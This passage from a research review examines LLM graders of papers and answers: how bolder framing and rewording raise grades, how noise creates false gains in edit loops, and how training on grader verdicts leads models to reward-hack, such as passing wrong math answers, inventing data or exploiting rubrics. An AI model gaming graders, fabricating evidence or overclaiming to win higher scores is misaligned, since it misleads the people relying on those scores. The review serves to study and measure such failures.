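| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

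Averaged over all these changes, rewriting had almost no effect on the grade. But the direction of the change mattered, mainly for features related to how strongly a paper makes its case. Elaborate vocabulary made no difference, unlike in Heilig's test with ornate fiction.

The graders lowered grades for cautious claims of novelty and scope more than they raised them for bold ones. A careful scientist who describes a result modestly could therefore get a lower grade than one who describes the same result confidently.

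The gain depended on the grader. When Opus 4.8 increased all six features at once, the grade from GPT-5-mini rose by 0.47 points, the grade from Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.19 and the grade from GPT-5.5 by 0.09. Sonnet 5 gave most single-feature rewrites a lower grade than the original. Yang and colleagues used only older or smaller graders, so their results may overstate how much the same loop would raise a stronger grader's grades.

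Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the graders to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average grade fell by 1.36 points, but the graders remained just as sensitive to wording. The average gap between the "more" and "less" versions was 0.27 points with the standard prompt and 0.34 with the strict one.

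Papers with low initial grades tended to rise after rewriting, and papers with high ones tended to fall. When the rewrite put more emphasis on favourable results, for example, papers that a grader had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points on average, while those rated between 8 and 10 lost 0.19. The change in grade depended little on how good human reviewers had thought the paper was. Much of the rise and fall could be chance, because each grader usually reviewed each version only once, and a paper that gets an unusually harsh review will probably get a kinder one next time even if nobody edits it. An author who revises only after a bad grade should therefore expect some improvement from luck alone.

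### Why further rewriting adds little

Li, Wang and colleagues ran the rewrite that pushed all six features upwards for three rounds, each time feeding the output into the next round. With Opus 4.8 as the rewriting model, the average gain under the standard prompt was 0.29 points after one round and 0.41 after two, and the third round added little. With GPT-5.5, the total gain after three rounds was only 0.08 points.

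This is probably because the first pass makes most of the available changes. Once a paper presents its results and contributions as favourably as the evidence allows, repeating the instruction changes little. Improving it further would take either new experiments or unsupported claims. This would also explain the plateau that Yang and colleagues found in papers with gaps in their experiments.

Adding a review step did not help either. In another version of the experiment, the rewriting model reviewed its own first revision and used that review to revise again. On average, the grades were slightly lower than those from a second pass without a review. The reviewer was usually a different model from the grader, so its comments may have been poor advice about what the grader would reward. But when GPT-5.5 was the rewriter, reviewer and grader, the paper still ended up with a slightly lower grade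 than the original.

This is hard to reconcile with the gains of more than a point that Yang and colleagues achieved using the grader's comments. One difference is that their loop discarded failed revisions, whereas Li, Wang and colleagues graded whatever the last round produced. Repeated rewriting is a weak search if nothing selects the better versions. Yang and colleagues' editing model could also use more than 20 kinds of edit, and their graders were easier to influence.

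A plateau may also end if the search continues longer. Li, Zhang and colleagues took one paper whose grade had not risen significantly after five rounds of rewording, and ran 50 rounds with more reviews per candidate. The grade rose by about another point. They had selected this one paper for the purpose, so the result shows only that a short search can miss gains a longer one would find. Judging whether a curve has flattened also requires a repeat-grading baseline, which a separate ten-round experiment included.

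### Does clearer writing deserve a higher grade?

Defenders of LLM grading can object that some of these higher grades were deserved. Clarity is part of a paper's quality, and the ICLR form asks reviewers to rate it. If a reviewer can find the main contribution only after a badly organised paper is rewritten, the second grade may be more accurate. Human experts also preferred the reworded papers in the *APRES* study.

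Baumann and colleagues reply that nobody supervised their rewrites and that, even if the text became clearer, papers would still become more alike. These are reasons to worry about the practice, but they don't show that the higher grades were wrong.

Yang and colleagues accept that clearer writing can earn a better review, but argue that clarity can't account for the whole change. They point out that changing a paper's framing worked better than polishing its sentences. The loop kept 49% of the rounds that changed the comparison with earlier research, against 28% of those that polished sentences. Each round usually combined several kinds of edit, so these figures can't isolate the effect of any one kind. Comparison with earlier work is also part of good presentation on the ICLR form, and reviewers can learn something useful from a fairer comparison.

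Li, Zhang and colleagues have a better reply, which is that the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. A new abstract gives a grader little reason to think better of the experiments when the rest of the paper hasn't changed. Exaggerated abstracts also raised grades for some papers, and so did paraphrases written under instructions not to change the meaning. Greater clarity is a poor explanation for either result. The researchers add that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones, but this is less convincing because they measured fluency by how well an old language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the text, and predictable text isn't necessarily clear.

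The paired rewrites by Li, Wang and colleagues are the most direct evidence against the objection. Simpler vocabulary and plainer technical language barely changed the grades, though they should have raised them noticeably if clarity were the cause. Bolder claims did raise the grade, and more cautious ones lowered it. Changes in the overall grade tended to follow the scores for contribution and soundness more closely than the score for presentation.

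Human readers may have the same weakness. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* analysed 8,485 ICLR submissions and found that papers with more visionary framing attracted more citations and media attention, even after adjusting for their peer reviews. Readers may be responding to the framing itself, or ambitious authors may do work whose value reviewers tend to miss.

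None of the four studies asked human reviewers to grade the papers before and after rewriting. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume experts would consider the two versions equally good, and the people who compared papers for Yang and colleagues judged only whether the content was the same. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the same edit can be an honest clarification or a manipulation, depending on whether the new framing fits the science. Someone who understands the research has to decide which it is.

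The missing test would give the original to one qualified reviewer and the revision to another, without telling either which version they had. It would need many papers because human reviewers often disagree. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between two reviewers' scores for the same ICLR paper. If each reviewer's score is typically off by 1.5 points, about 25 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 1.21 points, and about 175 would give the same chance of detecting a rise of 0.45.

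The objection about clarity would be right if the human grades rose as much as the LLM grades, but if the human grades stayed flat, the rise in the LLM grades would be reward hacking. The human grades could also show an average change close to zero because some papers became easier to follow while others began to overclaim, so the reviewers should say whether each paper's conclusions follow from its results.

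## When repeated editing leaves the grade where it was

If an unchanged text is graded ten times, the highest grade will, by chance, be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. Two large experiments from 2026 measured how much grades change without graded editing, and in both, the raw scores overstated the effect of the editing loop.

### How much of a rise is luck?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation by having two small OpenAI models grade each of 58 answers 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. The grades for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. Suppose an essay's grades average 6.0 and vary by the same amount. If a model grades the unedited essay ten times, the highest grade will average 6.0 + 1.54 × 0.60, or about 6.9. If the author makes a useless edit before each grading, the highest grade will still average about 6.9, and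 the author may well credit the edit that came just before it.

If the model grades the chosen version again, the new grade averages 6.0. One new grade isn't enough, because it can easily be off by 0.6. The original text also needs new grades, in case its first one was low by chance. With eleven new grades for each version, the margin of error on the difference between their average grades is about half a point.

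Yang and colleagues used steadier graders, whose repeated grades varied less than half as much. Part of the difference probably comes from temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated grades to this setting, depending on the model. Even a temperature of zero doesn't always remove the variation. When Yagubyan's two models compared pairs of answers at zero, they still departed from their own majority verdict 2.8% and 7.9% of the time. A steady grader can also be consistently wrong, and averaging its grades makes the result more precise without correcting the error.

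Luck can even imitate the usual shape of a learning curve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what happens when a loop keeps any version that beats the best so far, but no edit helps and the grading errors are independent. Out of N edits, the loop accepts on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Suppose that edits leave a text's quality unchanged, and that each edit is kept only if it receives the highest grade so far. If the grader's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.60 points, about two of ten edits will be kept on average. The average reported gain will be 0.34 points after the first edit, 0.70 after the fourth and 0.95 after the tenth. The grade would also rise quickly and then level off if the first edits had fixed the worst problems, so a plateau is not evidence that the earlier gains were real.

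Hu and Tang (2026) observed false gains of this kind in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had a model rewrite its own instructions for two sorting tasks and keep any rewrite that scored better on 16 test items. The scores came from an answer key, so the luck came from the small test, not a grader. When the starting instructions already worked well, the loops showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 percentage points, but accuracy on 600 held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

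Rerunning the same 16 items would not have exposed the error, because the final instructions would have suited those items just as well the second time. In their other experiments, Hu and Tang found that using 64 fresh items removed the average bias, although a single check was still off by about 6 points.

The baseline measurement itself needs repeating. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, and it appeared to learn six and forget nine. On another set of problems, they tightened their criterion for a newly solved problem until one comparison of the untrained model with itself showed no false gains. Over 110 such comparisons, that criterion still counted 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems as newly solved.

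### Ten rounds on 984 papers

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran the largest test of an edit loop against a repeat-grading baseline. They used 984 papers from the reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which had been rejected. The loop used Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model. In each round, the grader reviewed the paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and an editing model then made one kind of change to address one weakness in the review. The loop ran for ten rounds, each starting from the latest version even if the score had not risen.

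The researchers tried three editing instructions:

- The *constrained* instruction allowed only cosmetic edits. It ruled out new ideas, changes of meaning and anything that would require a new experiment.
- The *default* instruction followed the prompt that Baumann and colleagues had used for their single rewrites, without the parts that might encourage changes to content.
- The *adversarial* instruction told the editor to get the paper accepted by any means, including invented experiments and better numbers.

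For the baseline, the grader scored the unedited papers ten more times. The table compares the first and last scores. Cohen's d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect.

| Instruction | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
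| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |
| Constrained | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

Grades rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, but the first row shows that 27.1% rose without any editing, so the excess is about nine percentage points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the margin of error on that excess is about four percentage points either way. The excess only approximates the share of papers that editing affected, because a small real gain may not raise a paper's grade by half a point.

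Hatzel and colleagues counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.001. The constrained edits met this threshold, but the default edits (p = 0.012) and the adversarial edits (p = 0.004) did not, although both would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The study therefore does not show that those two instructions had no effect. The constrained and default instructions are also hard to compare because, although both allowed the same kinds of edit, the constrained one asked for improvements throughout the paper and a score of 5 out of 5, while the default one asked for minor edits.

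The weak result for fabrication surprised the researchers, who offer two explanations. Invented methods may contradict the rest of the paper, and the next review may penalise the contradiction. The editing model's safety training may also have made it less likely to invent evidence. It almost always chose to add descriptions of new experiments, and rarely chose to change results or make up proofs.

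The scores fit the first explanation better. Adversarial edits raised the scores of almost as many papers as constrained edits did, but they also lowered the scores of more, as we would expect if some additions caused new problems. The safety explanation is only partly convincing, because describing an experiment nobody ran is already fabrication. The adversarial edits did have a significant effect on rejected papers (d = 0.24), but almost none on accepted papers (d = 0.03), which presumably had fewer gaps to fill.

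Using Qwen as the grader made any effect harder to detect, because it was by far the least consistent of the three models for which Hatzel and colleagues repeated the reviews. Depending on the wording of the review prompt, between 52% and 85% of papers received at least one different score across three Qwen reviews, compared with 9% to 27% for Llama 3.3.

The loop was also a much weaker search than the one Yang and colleagues ran, so the two results are compatible. The loop made ten small edits with no selection, and its noisy grade moved slightly. Yang and colleagues made eight larger revisions with selection, and their grades, which were steadier, moved a good deal.

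### Forty-nine pairs of writers and graders

Repeated editing can raise grades much further when the writer can change the work itself. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, adapted an assignment from an undergraduate statistics course. The writer, an AI agent, chose a question, downloaded real data, wrote code to analyse it and wrote a short paper. Software then ran the code from scratch and reported any failures. A grader scored the project on a 26-item rubric, which the writer had seen from the start, and commented on each item that fell short. The writer revised the project twice.

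Seven models from five developers each served as writer and as grader, which made 49 pairs, and each pair ran three times. The average grade rose from 59% to 76%, and most of the gain came from the first revision. About a third of the gain came from projects whose grade rose from zero, the rubric's grade for a few serious breaches such as using invented data. Without those projects, the average rose from 70% to 80%.

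Alexander had each grader score the final projects three times to measure noise. Two grades of the same project typically differed by just under 4 points out of 100, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.4. After the first revision, 45% of the changes in grade were smaller than the grader's typical difference between repeat grades, and after the second, 51% were. An author who sees one project go from 83 to 86 has therefore learned very little. But averaging over 147 runs reduces this noise to well under a point, so it can't explain a rise of 17 points.

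Unlike the studies with human readers, the experiment also tested revision without grades. Each writer revised its first projects twice more with the same time and number of tool calls, but without the grader's comments or the report on its code. The other six models then graded the results. First projects averaged 58%, projects revised without feedback 65%, and projects revised with feedback 73%. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from the chance to keep working.

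Much of the rest came from one writer, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It often made up its data and didn't fix this breach until a grader pointed it out, so it reached 45% with feedback but only 8% without. The averages excluding Haiku were 78% with feedback and 74% without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also benefited, reaching 87% with feedback and 78% without.

These comparisons are stronger evidence than the loop's own grades, but they aren't a full held-out check. One of the six graders had usually guided the revisions, and all six applied the rubric the writer was working to. No human judges assessed the revised projects. Alexander acknowledges that the writers may have been targeting the rubric without improving the underlying work.

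Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other six graders did. This gap may reflect leniency rather than favouritism, because some models give everyone high scores. On the same set of projects, the graders' averages ranged from 55% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Haiku and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lenient Haiku and Gemini scored their own projects 37 and 23 points above the other graders' average, while the stricter Opus and GPT-6 Sol scored theirs 7 and 3 points below it.

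If Haiku were equally lenient with every writer, its leniency could explain at most 23 of its 37 points. Most of the rest may come from its inability to detect its own mistakes. GPT-6 Sol gave the data in Haiku's first projects an average of 2 out of 10, while Haiku gave it 9. A writer whose grader misses a problem has little reason to fix it, whether or not the grader favours its own work.

### Where grades stall

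Grades can stop rising for several unrelated reasons, and only some of them suggest that the grader is hard to exploit.

| Condition | Evidence | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Little room to improve | In Alexander's study, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol started at 92% and 89% | Rose by 3 and 4 points |
| Grade already at the maximum | Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 100% to 6 of the 21 first projects it graded | Usually stayed at 100% |
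| Noisy grader | In *Review Arcade*, 55% of unedited papers had a different score at the end | Rises and falls largely cancelled out |
| Edits that cause damage | In Alexander's study, 26 of 294 revisions broke a project that had worked | Can fall |
| Defects that words can't repair | Yang and colleagues reworded papers with gaps in their experiments | Levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10 |

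Room to improve also helps to explain which papers gained in *Review Arcade*. Under the constrained instruction, scores rose for 42.4% of rejected papers and 32.8% of accepted ones. Bad luck in the first grading can't explain this difference, because human reviewers had decided which papers to reject. Without editing, scores rose slightly less often for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

When a grader gives the maximum grade, the writer has no comments to act on, even if the work still has serious faults. Partly for this reason, projects in Alexander's study improved least on average when Gemini was the grader.

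A coarse scale can hide improvement too. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a test of choosing the best of four chatbot answers, in which an LLM judge gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. Choosing by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The judge could often tell the answers apart when asked to compare them directly, which raised the share from 21% to 61% when there were two answers to choose from. An author whose grade stays at 7 may therefore have improved the text by less than the scale can register.

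Even a good comment can lead to a worse draft. In one of Alexander's runs, Haiku gave a project by Gemini 99%, with a single comment about the discussion section. Gemini rewrote that section, but its command also corrupted two pieces of formatting code. It used up its remaining tool calls trying to repair them, and the grade fell to 89%. Overall, the main danger was running out of time or tool calls. Writers that finished before reaching a limit broke 2 of 115 working projects, while those that were cut off broke 24 of 99.

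Rewording can't make a proposed method perform better, as Zhao and colleagues note about their own loop. Alexander's writers could run new analyses, which probably explains why the weaker ones improved so much.

Papers that never get past a threshold are harder to interpret. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a conference in which language models reviewed papers and revised the rejected ones. After one revision, average scores rose by 0.36 points for papers by people and 0.30 for papers by language models. Some of that rise was probably luck, because papers entered the second round only if they had scored badly in the first. After five revisions, the reviewers had accepted every paper by a language model and all but 5% of the papers by people. The remaining papers may have had defects that no rewriting could fix, or the reviewers may have been biased against them, as the study suggests.

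### Resistant or insensitive?

Even a useless grader can produce the flat grade that defenders of LLM grading might take as a sign of resistance to gaming. A grader that gave every paper 2.5 out of 5 could never be gamed, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between papers. In *Review Arcade*, this constant guess missed human reviewers' average scores by 0.64 points, while the best of the five models missed by 0.70.

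Editing a paper can have little effect on the grades some real AI reviewers give. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on papers with planted text designed to influence them. AgentReview's scores barely moved, probably because it gives nearly every paper between 4 and 6. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that scores in reviews written entirely by language models hardly rose with the paper's quality, as judged by a separate human review. An author could therefore improve a paper's experiments and still get about the same grade from such a reviewer.

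One has to change the substance of the work and see whether the grade changes to tell whether a grader is resistant to gaming or just insensitive to quality. To test this, Alexander made seven copies of a finished project that had scored well and planted a different fault in each. Every grader then scored each copy three times.

| Fault | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Haiku 4.5 | All seven graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
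| None | 82 | 92 | 100 | 95 |
| Invented data, described as downloaded | 0 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Adjustment missing from the analysis but described in the paper | 77 | 77 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 82 | 87 | 100 | 92 |
| Code checks that check nothing | 80 | 88 | 100 | 92 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 83 | 90 | 100 | 93 |
| Claim to estimate a cause from a mere association | 85 | 86 | 100 | 93 |
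| Broken reference to a table | 84 | 93 | 100 | 95 |

Six of the seven graders gave zero for invented data, as the rubric required. The other faults lowered the grade by at most 5 points on average, and a false headline result lowered it by only 3. Haiku's grade was stable because it gave full marks to every copy, including the one with invented data. GPT-6 Sol did better than most, taking off 15 points for the missing adjustment and 5 for the false headline, both more than its usual variation.

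A grader that deducts only a few points may still have noticed the fault, because the rubric limits the penalty. The results section is worth 10 of the 108 points, so a grader that noticed the false headline and gave no credit for the results would have lowered the total by only about 9%. The test also used a single project, but it shows how a revision could introduce a false claim and barely change the grade.

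Graders that are sensitive to quality aren't necessarily resistant to changes in presentation either. On 64 conference papers, the three graders in the study by Yang and colleagues gave accepted papers about one point more than rejected ones, and their scores correlated at roughly 0.6 with the average human score. The same graders raised their grades by 1.21 points on average when only the presentation changed, which is slightly more than the typical difference between a rejected paper and an accepted one.

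## What happens when the grade trains the model

A training run gives a grader tens of thousands of chances to reward something it shouldn't, compared with ten when an author revises a text ten times. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with a grader marking 256 answers at each step, or 76,800 in all.

Suppose one answer in 100 uses a trick, such as a confident opening phrase with no solution after it, and the grader accepts the trick 75% of the time. An author who submits ten drafts has a 7% chance of being rewarded for it at least once. The training run would reward it about twice per step, and each reward makes the model slightly more likely to use it again. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, one in 100 was about the lowest starting rate at which a trick took hold. The successful tricks had earned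 between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took hold.

Tricks that the model rarely produces may never take hold. Lyu and colleagues had planted these tricks by first fine-tuning the model on examples of them. In a run without planted examples, the model produced the tricks only five times in 76,800 answers, and none took hold. The tricks also failed to take hold on easy problems. Training reinforces answers that score above average for their problem, so it reinforces an accepted trick most when honest attempts fail.

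### Habits that carry over to new questions

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs on short factual questions to examine which habits a model carries over from its training questions to new ones. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the grader would probably accept the answer. They trained the model on 750 questions in each run, then tested it on about 750 new ones.

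Errors the model learned about individual answers mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a grader accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. The grader's knowledge barely carried over either. Even training with the answer key corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions.

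Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. Its training questions included twelve about former-state capitals that it answered correctly, but a strict grader rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 states, although none of them had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had previously failed to answer for, so training had not erased most of the answers.

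To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance set them by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the model refused 5% of the questions about unseen capitals when all twelve verdicts were "accept" and 90% when all were "reject". Its overall accuracy and abstention rate gave little sign of a problem.

Models also carried habits of form over to new questions. In all eight runs that tested this, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. Such habits aren't always harmful. One model learned to reply in full sentences and, on one set of questions, correctly answered a third of those it had previously got wrong. But essay grades depend heavily on form, so a model that learns to raise one grader's scores by making bolder claims would probably make them in essays on any subject.

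### A model that learns to pass its own answers

School mathematics is a good place to look for reward hacking, because an answer key can serve as the held-out check. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write four answers to each of 128 questions and grade them without seeing the correct answers. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Each run went through this process twice.

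On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. These figures are averages over three runs with very similar results. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 0.9 with no clear gain in accuracy.

Zhou deliberately kept the accuracy low. Qwen3-4B can solve most school mathematics problems, but Zhou switched off its extended reasoning and made it answer in a terse, fixed format. This left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before, and they were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

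### Why the gap depends on accuracy

Let *a* be the model's accuracy. The grader accepts some share of the correct answers, its true-positive rate (TPR), and some share of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate (FPR). Correct answers make up a share *a* of the total and wrong ones 1 − *a*, so the pass rate *p* is

p = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

Before training, Zhou's figures give

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

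After training, the acceptance rates that Zhou reports for one of the three runs, combined with the average accuracy, give

0.202 × 0.965 + 0.798 × 0.906 = 0.195 + 0.723 = 0.918

This figure is a little below the three-run average of 0.938 because that run had the least inflation. The grader treated correct answers almost the same as before, and the whole increase came from wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 28% before training to 21% afterwards, so a pass was almost no indication of whether an answer was right.

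Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between the grade and the truth:

p − a = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR)

The last term can't be negative and FPR can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − *a*. Grading can overstate accuracy by at most 80 percentage points for a model that is right 20% of the time, and by at most 10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

This bound is true by arithmetic, since no grader can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A version based on accuracy before training could fail, but only if training made the model less accurate. The experiments measure how close training gets to the bound.

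| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B model, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

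The two settings with high accuracy showed little or no gap, but this doesn't mean the grader was reliable there. With full reasoning, it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but there were few of them. On the factual questions, the gap was negative because the grader rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

Accuracy limits how much the pass rate can inflate, and the grader's leniency affects how close a model gets to that limit. When Llama-3.1-8B both wrote and graded, it accepted only 13% of wrong answers at the start, and the inflation was weaker. Chance also matters. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, but the other two runs showed no inflation despite using the same method.

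Zhou also ran a control to test whether the training method itself caused the inflation. It used the same method but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer. The gap moved by less than a point, so the inflation came from the grader's verdicts. Accuracy rose by only about three points, which shows that this short training taught the model little even with a perfect reward. A longer run might allow more learning and more exploitation.

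### Why three graders still passed wrong answers

One remedy is to accept an answer only if several graders all accept it. Zhou tried this with models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. After training, the panel still accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average over three runs, and 55% in the run with the mildest inflation.

In the milder run, the three graders separately accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would accept

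0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47

or 47%. The actual figure was higher because the graders tended to accept the same wrong answers. But most of the 55% needs no such overlap, since graders that lenient would often agree by chance. The same calculation for the answers before training gives 24%, against an actual 44%.

The model was trained only on the Qwen grader's verdicts, but Llama and Gemma also became more likely to accept its wrong answers. After training, all three graders accepted 255 wrong answers to questions where at least one of them had not accepted the earlier answer. For 117 of those questions, none of them had accepted it. The panel also accepted only 64% of correct answers, so its verdicts barely separated right from wrong.

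Zhou's explanation is that all three graders respond to how plausible an answer looks. If they share that signal, an answer that looks plausible enough will pass any panel in which extra votes to accept can't cause a rejection, including panels that require a majority or a unanimous vote. This theorem wouldn't apply to a panel that included a grader with a different source of information, such as a calculator.

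Training on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers that passed the whole panel from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen grader not used in the reward accepted 85%, up from 56%. Yue and Vance found the same weakness in the other direction, with graders rejecting correct answers. A majority vote of five graders rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state capitals, and the two models trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of those they had known.

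### Making the grader answer first

Zhou next told the grader to solve each problem itself before grading, and to reject the answer when unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. A stricter procedure required the grader to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the model's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the model's answer throughout.

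Under this rule, a wrong answer passes only if the grader independently makes the same mistake. The grader solved about 93% of the problems, so if it worked independently it would accept at most about 7% of wrong answers, and usually fewer, because two solvers who both go wrong often get different answers. The 71.9% rate in the earlier test is about ten times that limit, so the answer in front of the grader must have influenced its verdict, whatever its instructions said.

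The figures of 0.719 and 0.012 come from a sample of 128 questions, so 0.012 represents only about one wrong answer. A larger test supports the result. When the grader solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the model's answers, its false-positive rate was again about 0.01, and it accepted 97% of correct answers.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than independence. In the Gemma runs, the grader had up to 2,048 tokens (word pieces) to solve a problem itself, but only 256 to assess an answer it was shown.

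Zhou then used the independent grader's verdict as the training reward. The grader accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. The inflation disappeared, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

It also needs a grader that can do the task. In a programming test, a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and a grader chose among them. With an 8-billion-parameter grader, the grader's pass rate for the chosen programs was 38 percentage points higher than the share that actually worked. Requiring that grader to commit to its own solution first reduced the gap to 23 points. The same requirement increased the gap for a 1.7-billion-parameter grader, from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

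The mathematics experiment avoided this difficulty because its grader could solve 93% of the problems, while the same model with its reasoning suppressed got about 20% right. In practice, developers often want to train a model on problems that are hard for it even with full reasoning, and a grader of the same strength would fail on many of them too. All the models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026. Larger models may be harder to mislead as graders, or better at misleading a grader.

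Essays are a more basic obstacle, because two good essays on the same question can reach opposite conclusions. A grader could write its own essay before reading the student's, but a mismatch wouldn't be a reason to reject the student's. The grader could still check parts of an essay this way. It could work out for itself that the librarian's visits rose by 800, but it couldn't calculate a single correct way to explain why. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that graders might commit to a rubric or to tests that a computer can run.

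### Rubric training under a second grader

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini grading the answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks graded by both GPT-4o mini and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first. The score from Claude peaked at 31% around step 240 and averaged 28% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%. On the science benchmark, the score from Claude fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

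The best evidence of hacking here is that one medical score fell while the other rose. The 44-point difference between them isn't evidence by itself, because one grader may be stricter. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either grader can't make the scores move in opposite directions, but they acknowledge that a bias that changes with the style of the answers could.

One attempted fix was to remove a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. With the largest model, this raised the average science benchmark score late in training from 50% to 57%. The score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change.

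In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how much the grader's quality matters by training the same model with two graders, GPT-4o mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies. At each check, they looked at the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected.

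This share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o mini as the grader on medical questions, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders made similar kinds of mistake. In about a third of the cases, a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one, such as the dose of a drug but not the time to take it.

A model can improve overall even as its share of undeserved credit rises. On HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had kept three-quarters of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving at its last check.

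Some problems remained with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with this grader to the untrained model on 86% of questions. Without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78%. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were responsible. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. A long answer that covers everything can score well under such a rubric even if some of it is false. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training on a more balanced rubric.

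It also isn't clear which verdict to trust, because no doctor compared the two sets of answers. The trained model did better on the physicians' criteria, but the panel preferred the untrained one overall. In the earlier studies of research plans and short stories, human readers preferred the models trained with rubrics, though the plans were generated before the graders' scores diverged.

### Planted biases and real ones

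Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this uncertainty by introducing the flaw themselves. They added a bonus to an LLM grader's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. They tested each feature on two sets of tasks and tracked the score without the bonus as a measure of quality.

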